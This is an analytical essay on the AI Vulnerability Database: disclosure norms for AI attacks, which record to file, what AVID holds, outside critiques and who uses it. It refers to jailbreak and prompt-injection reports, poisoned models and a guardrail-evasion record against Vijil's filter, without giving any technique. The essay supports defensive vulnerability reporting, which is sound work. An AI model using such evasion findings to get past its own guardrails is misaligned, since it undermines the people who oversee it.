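In ordinary software, someone who finds a vulnerability usually tells the supplier first and waits an agreed time before publishing, so that the supplier can release a fix. Bieringer and colleagues doubt that this will work for attacks on AI, because there may be no fix to wait for. It may also be unclear who should provide one, since the cause could be in the training data, a reused model or the code. In 2020, machine-learning researchers usually published attacks without warning anybody.

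Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and release them in batches. This would give providers time to restrict access or add other protections, even if they couldn't repair the model. If the affected model is secret, an independent body could show the same failure on a public one. Their proposal also challenges AVID, because they think AI security reporting should identify which weaknesses attackers are exploiting, since almost every model is already known to have some. A scan can't show which weaknesses are being exploited, although it can show how two models compare on the same attack.

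*When it comes to AI incidents*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that the OECD's common reporting framework lacks fields for classifying vulnerabilities. Without information on how easily an attacker could repeat the harm, it is hard to judge whether publishing an incident report would do more good than damage.

### Which record to file

| What you have | File first | Consider adding |
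|---|---|---|
| A bug in an AI application or framework that an attacker could exploit | CVE | An AVID report citing the CVE number |
| A model that somebody deliberately poisoned | A CVE request, which the CNA may refuse | An AVID report naming the exact file |
| A measured tendency in a named model or dataset | AVID report | An AIID issue, if a public source describes the possible harm |
| A published attack on a whole class of models | AIID issue | An AVID report for each model tested |
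| Harm, or harm that outside intervention prevented | AIID incident | An AVID report if the failure is reproducible; a CVE if a software bug contributed |
| A repeat of a known incident, with the same system and similar causes and harms | AIID variant | An AVID report if there is new test evidence |

Some of these options may be unavailable. AIID requires a public source, so a private test result has to be published elsewhere first. The 2020 CVE rules excluded products that were neither publicly available nor licensable, which would rule out a hiring model a company built for its own use.

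Filing more than one record makes sense when each would help different people. The post on the OECD's site describes a facial recognition system that fails to recognise people with certain features as human. This can harm those people, and it may also let an intruder get past a security camera by altering their features. The harm belongs in AIID and the measured error rate in AVID, with each record linking to the other. If the camera's software has a fixable flaw, the finder should also report it to the manufacturer or the relevant CNA. The finder should then keep instructions for evading the camera out of both public records until the manufacturer has had time to respond.

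## Judging how much AVID covers and who uses it

A record in AVID helps only people who check it, and they will check it only if AVID covers the models and tools they use. On 23 March 2026, AVID's public list held 740 reports and about 40 older vulnerability entries. The list ended at R0709, and AVID has since added more, including the Deeplearning4J record, R1113, so the proportions below may have changed.

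### What AVID holds

AVID has 5 reports with 2022 numbers, 3 with 2023 numbers, none for 2024, 25 for 2025 and 707 for 2026. The titles of the 2026 reports show which are garak scans, benchmark results or CVEs. The other origins in this table are inferences from the contributors Majumdar named in the relaunch post.

| Origin | 2026 reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Garak scans of six models | 511 | 72% |
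| Restated CVEs | 93 | 13% |
| Jailbreaks and prompt injections, apparently from 0DIN | 66 | 9% |
| Flaws in AI products, apparently from Mindgard | 26 | 4% |
| Bias benchmarks run with Inspect | 7 | 1% |
| Other findings | 4 | 1% |

Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, and Mindgard sells AI security testing. Their 92 reports and the four other findings are the only ones likely to have been submitted by the people who found the flaws, so such submissions number at most 96, or 14% of the year's total. The number could be much lower, because the titles don't show whether the finders submitted these reports or AVID copied them from public disclosures.

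Majumdar announced 277 new reports at the relaunch. Removing the benchmark results and five of the six garak scans from the 2026 list leaves exactly 277. If those are the reports Majumdar announced, the other 430 on the list all came from scanners and benchmarks.

AVID also borrowed most of its vulnerability entries. Judging by their titles, 16 restate case studies from MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and about 17 restate AIID incidents. Only about six are AVID's own, three on bias in language models and three on ChatGPT. These mostly describe unintentional failures, which are what the database adds to ATLAS, according to AVID's FAQ.

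The reports have also shifted away from bias, one of the silent failures that ARVA wanted a database to cover. All five reports from 2022 measured gender or other demographic bias. In 2026, only the seven benchmark results, about 1% of the year's reports, did so directly, although some garak probes test for slurs and other abusive language.

Since 2025, AVID has published scan or benchmark results for 11 models. Anyone can download nine of them, and OpenAI hosts the other two, gpt-4o-mini and gpt-5-nano. None of the 11 is a Claude model, although the relaunch post names Claude as an example of what AVID covers. Some 0DIN findings affect "multiple models", which may include Claude. Developers can't infer anything about a model's safety from the lack of an AVID record.

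### Why the totals mislead

AVID files the result of each garak probe as a separate report, even when the model passed the test. Five of the six models have 88 reports each. The sixth, Mistral-Small-24B, has 71 because 17 tests have no published result, including all eight in garak's web-injection group. Its lower count therefore doesn't mean it is safer. If AVID filed each garak scan as a single report, the 2026 total would fall from 707 to 202.

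AIID's size also depends on whether incidents or reports are counted. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) gives totals of 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports for March 2026, taken from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. An AIID incident therefore has about four reports on average, whereas a single AVID report may describe a test in which nobody was harmed. Because the units differ, it makes no sense to say that AIID is two or seven times as large as AVID.

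AIID has gaps of its own, because it depends largely on news coverage. Reporters will cover a fatal car crash but may not cover a scheduling program that gives some employees worse shifts. A rise in the number of incidents AIID records could therefore mean more harm or more journalists interested in AI. Krawczyk and colleagues also found that most AIID records contain only the basic facts, because editors fill in the optional classifications of harm and technical cause inconsistently. A count of AIID incidents by cause would therefore miss many of them.

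Comparing AVID's CVE records with an outside count of AI-related CVEs is a fairer test of its coverage. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* counted 2,130 for 2025. AVID's March list had 58 CVE records dated that year, less than 3% of Trend Micro's count. Trend Micro is a security vendor and uses a broad definition that includes graphics processors and general machine-learning software. *FLARE-AI* mentions only two machine-learning CVEs in total. The percentage depends heavily on the definition, but by Trend Micro's count AVID is far from complete.

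AVID's coverage seems to follow the feeds it happened to import, so months with few CVE records probably don't reflect a shortage of flaws. Nearly all the CVE records from before 2026 are dated between September 2024 and 9 April 2025. After that there is only one, for the web browser Dia, until February 2026, when AVID's list has 34 in three weeks. At least 33 of those concern a single product, the AI agent OpenClaw. Majumdar credits one group of CVEs to a series of security digests by the company Mileva and another to a project called OpenClawCVEs.

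### What outside researchers made of AVID

Krawczyk and colleagues, at the Polish research arm of the telecoms company Orange, looked for sources that could supply a database of threats to AI systems. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for six phrases, such as "AI vulnerabilities", then read the papers they found and followed up the references. They also found 40 vulnerability entries and 10 reports on AVID's website. They concluded that AVID "shows promise but needs more contributors", and rated AIID and MITRE ATLAS as the most mature and reliable sources. They explain how they found papers, but not how they rated a database's reliability.

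The relaunch has made their count out of date. They saw two reports for 2025, whereas the March list has 25, so they probably worked from an older copy. But their complaint was about contributors, and the jump from 10 reports to 740 is not evidence that more people are contributing, because one person with a scanner can produce several hundred reports in a week.

In 2024, Pispa and Halunen compared AVID's taxonomy with five other frameworks and guides in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*, then proposed their own. Their main objection was that AVID covers only model development and omits problems that arise after deployment, such as a sensor whose readings gradually get worse. Krawczyk and colleagues repeat this claim.

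The claim is at least overstated. AVID's lifecycle view has a deployment stage, and its performance domain includes data drift, in which incoming data gradually stops resembling the training data. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce both in their paper, and their example of an AVID report has the deployment tag. A narrower objection is sound. AVID has no separate stage for running, maintaining and retraining a system once it is in use, so a tester who finds a flaw in a system's third year of operation has to file it under deployment.

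Pispa and Halunen also thought some categories were too broad, such as environmental safety, and others too narrow, such as excessive queries. Their best example was AVID's category for models whose overall behaviour nobody can explain. They accepted that explanations are useful but asked what the vulnerability was. Such a model may work well, so the tag doesn't identify anything that has gone wrong. Organisations that dislike AVID's categories can add labels from other taxonomies, but this doesn't improve the categories themselves.

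*FLARE-AI* has the most detailed comparison. Its researchers examined 12 systems for reporting AI flaws or incidents and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. AVID's form had 13 to 19 fields, depending on the answers, and 6 were required. MITRE ATLAS's form had 53, of which 15 were required. AVID's form covered 11 kinds of information, compared with 9 for AIID's and 19 for ATLAS's. So AVID asked for relatively little, though its early submitters found the form a burden.

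AVID was one of nine systems with a route to public disclosure, but it was also one of four, including AIID, for which the researchers recorded no process for sharing reports with other bodies or coordinating a response. Filing with AVID may therefore not alert the developer. AVID didn't let people report anonymously, which could put off an employee who finds a flaw in their employer's product. The researchers looked at AVID's form in July 2025, before the relaunch, so some of this may have changed. The study was not entirely independent of AVID, since one co-author, Nathan Butters, belongs to ARVA, and three of the experts came from ARVA or AVID.

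*FLARE-AI* found five problems across the 12 systems:

- People who find flaws often don't know where to report them or what will happen next.
- Each system accepts different kinds of flaw and classifies them differently.
- Forms ask for different information and often omit details that developers need, such as the model's version.
- Organisations rarely pass reports on, so a person who finds a flaw in several companies' models has to contact each company.
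- Few systems explain what to do when the evidence itself is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse material.

AVID's schema shares the version problem, and its form lacked guidance on illegal evidence, which only AIID's had among the 12.

### Who uses AVID

Several other projects have built AVID's format or taxonomy into their tools. The scanner in Giskard, an open-source framework for testing machine-learning models, uses AVID's taxonomy, according to Giskard's documentation. In *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*, Dora and Majumdar explain that users can export scan results as AVID reports and either submit them or keep them for their own use. ModsysML, another testing tool, saves its results as an AVID report on the user's computer. *FLARE-AI* produces output designed to fit AVID's schema.

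These integrations show that other developers found AVID's format worth supporting, but not how many people use it. None of the 740 titles in the March list mentions Giskard or ModsysML, although a title need not name the tool. Garak, by contrast, has 511 reports, but AVID may have run those scans itself. Giskard now keeps its AVID page in its legacy documentation, so that integration may no longer be current.

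A listing, such as AVID's entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, is even weaker evidence of use, because its writer may not have used the database. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, AVID's group has 13 members, 26 followers and no public datasets. These figures are a poor measure of readership, since AVID publishes its records elsewhere, but they are no sign of a large following.

A developer changing something because of an AVID record would be better evidence. Neither Majumdar's relaunch post nor the outside assessments' discussions of AVID give an example. Fixes for the restated CVEs would be hard to credit to AVID, because the developer would normally have heard about the flaw through CVE first. Some of the OpenClaw titles describe protections that the developers had already strengthened.

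A developer might also read an AVID record and choose a different model, which would leave no public trace. But a developer who fixed a problem because of an AVID record might cite the record's number in release notes or security notices, which often cite CVE numbers. A researcher could search these documents for AVID numbers and check whether each record came before the fix.

AVID could also gather evidence itself by repeating its tests. The March list has no model that AVID tested twice with the same probe or benchmark, and few results for comparing an older model with its successor. Running the same probes on each new version would show whether recorded weaknesses remain. These repeat tests wouldn't show that the records caused any improvement, but a weakness that persisted through three versions would be a strong sign that nobody had acted on it.

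### Does automatic import add knowledge?

Because contributors are scarce, Majumdar wants AVID to "populate itself" from scanners and audit tools. The relaunch post promises a new release every one or two weeks. Automation is a sensible response to a form that people disliked filling in, but whether it adds knowledge depends on what AVID imports.

The 93 CVE records add the least, since AVID contributes little to them except tags. Four are listed with only a CVE number as their title, and two OpenClaw records have the same title but different CVE numbers. The repeated title may be a mistake by AVID or in the data it imported. People who rely on AVID's copy should check the original CVE records.

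People can copy old findings too. One of the two reports from 2025 that didn't come from a benchmark describes a model that judged a neutral sentence about a film differently depending on which country the sentence named. Krawczyk and colleagues show that the report's evidence was a tweet from March 2022 and that the model's documentation already mentioned the bias.

The garak and Inspect results make up 518 of the 707 reports, or 73%, and appear to be new measurements of particular models. A developer choosing between gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3n can compare their results on 88 probes without running the probes themselves. This could save a small company with no testing staff several days of work.

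But a scanner tests only for weaknesses that somebody has already written a probe for, so it can find known problems in a new model but can't identify new kinds of problems. AVID still depends on people to notice those, such as whoever reported in January 2023 that ChatGPT was attributing papers to the wrong authors. Anyone can also run garak on a downloadable model, so using existing scan results saves only time and computing power.

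Automatic import therefore fills part of the gap that volunteers left. It gives AVID up-to-date measurements of known weaknesses, but few first-hand discoveries and little on the silent, unintentional failures that ARVA emphasised in 2023. AVID could record more of those failures without new volunteers by using its Inspect importer for more bias and reliability benchmarks.

### A flaw in the founder's own product

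AVID-2026-R0432, from the batch that apparently came from Mindgard, is titled "Vijil Prompt Injection Guardrail Evasion". A guardrail is a filter that blocks harmful or manipulative text in a model's input or output. Majumdar co-founded Vijil, so a database he helped start lists a flaw in his own company's product.

AVID deserves credit for including the record about Vijil. Majumdar could easily have left it out to protect the company, and few people would have noticed. The same batch has five similar records about guardrails from Nvidia, Protect AI, Meta and Microsoft, and listing only those would have made Vijil look better than its competitors.

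But one record isn't enough to show that AVID is independent. Somebody at AVID decides which feeds to import, which models to scan and when to publish, and each of these choices could help or hurt a company that competes with Vijil. Vijil sells AI testing, so it also benefits if more developers come to see scan results as a normal part of building AI systems. None of this is evidence of bias, but AVID should state Majumdar's interest on records about Vijil and its competitors, and have somebody with no stake in any of these companies review those records.
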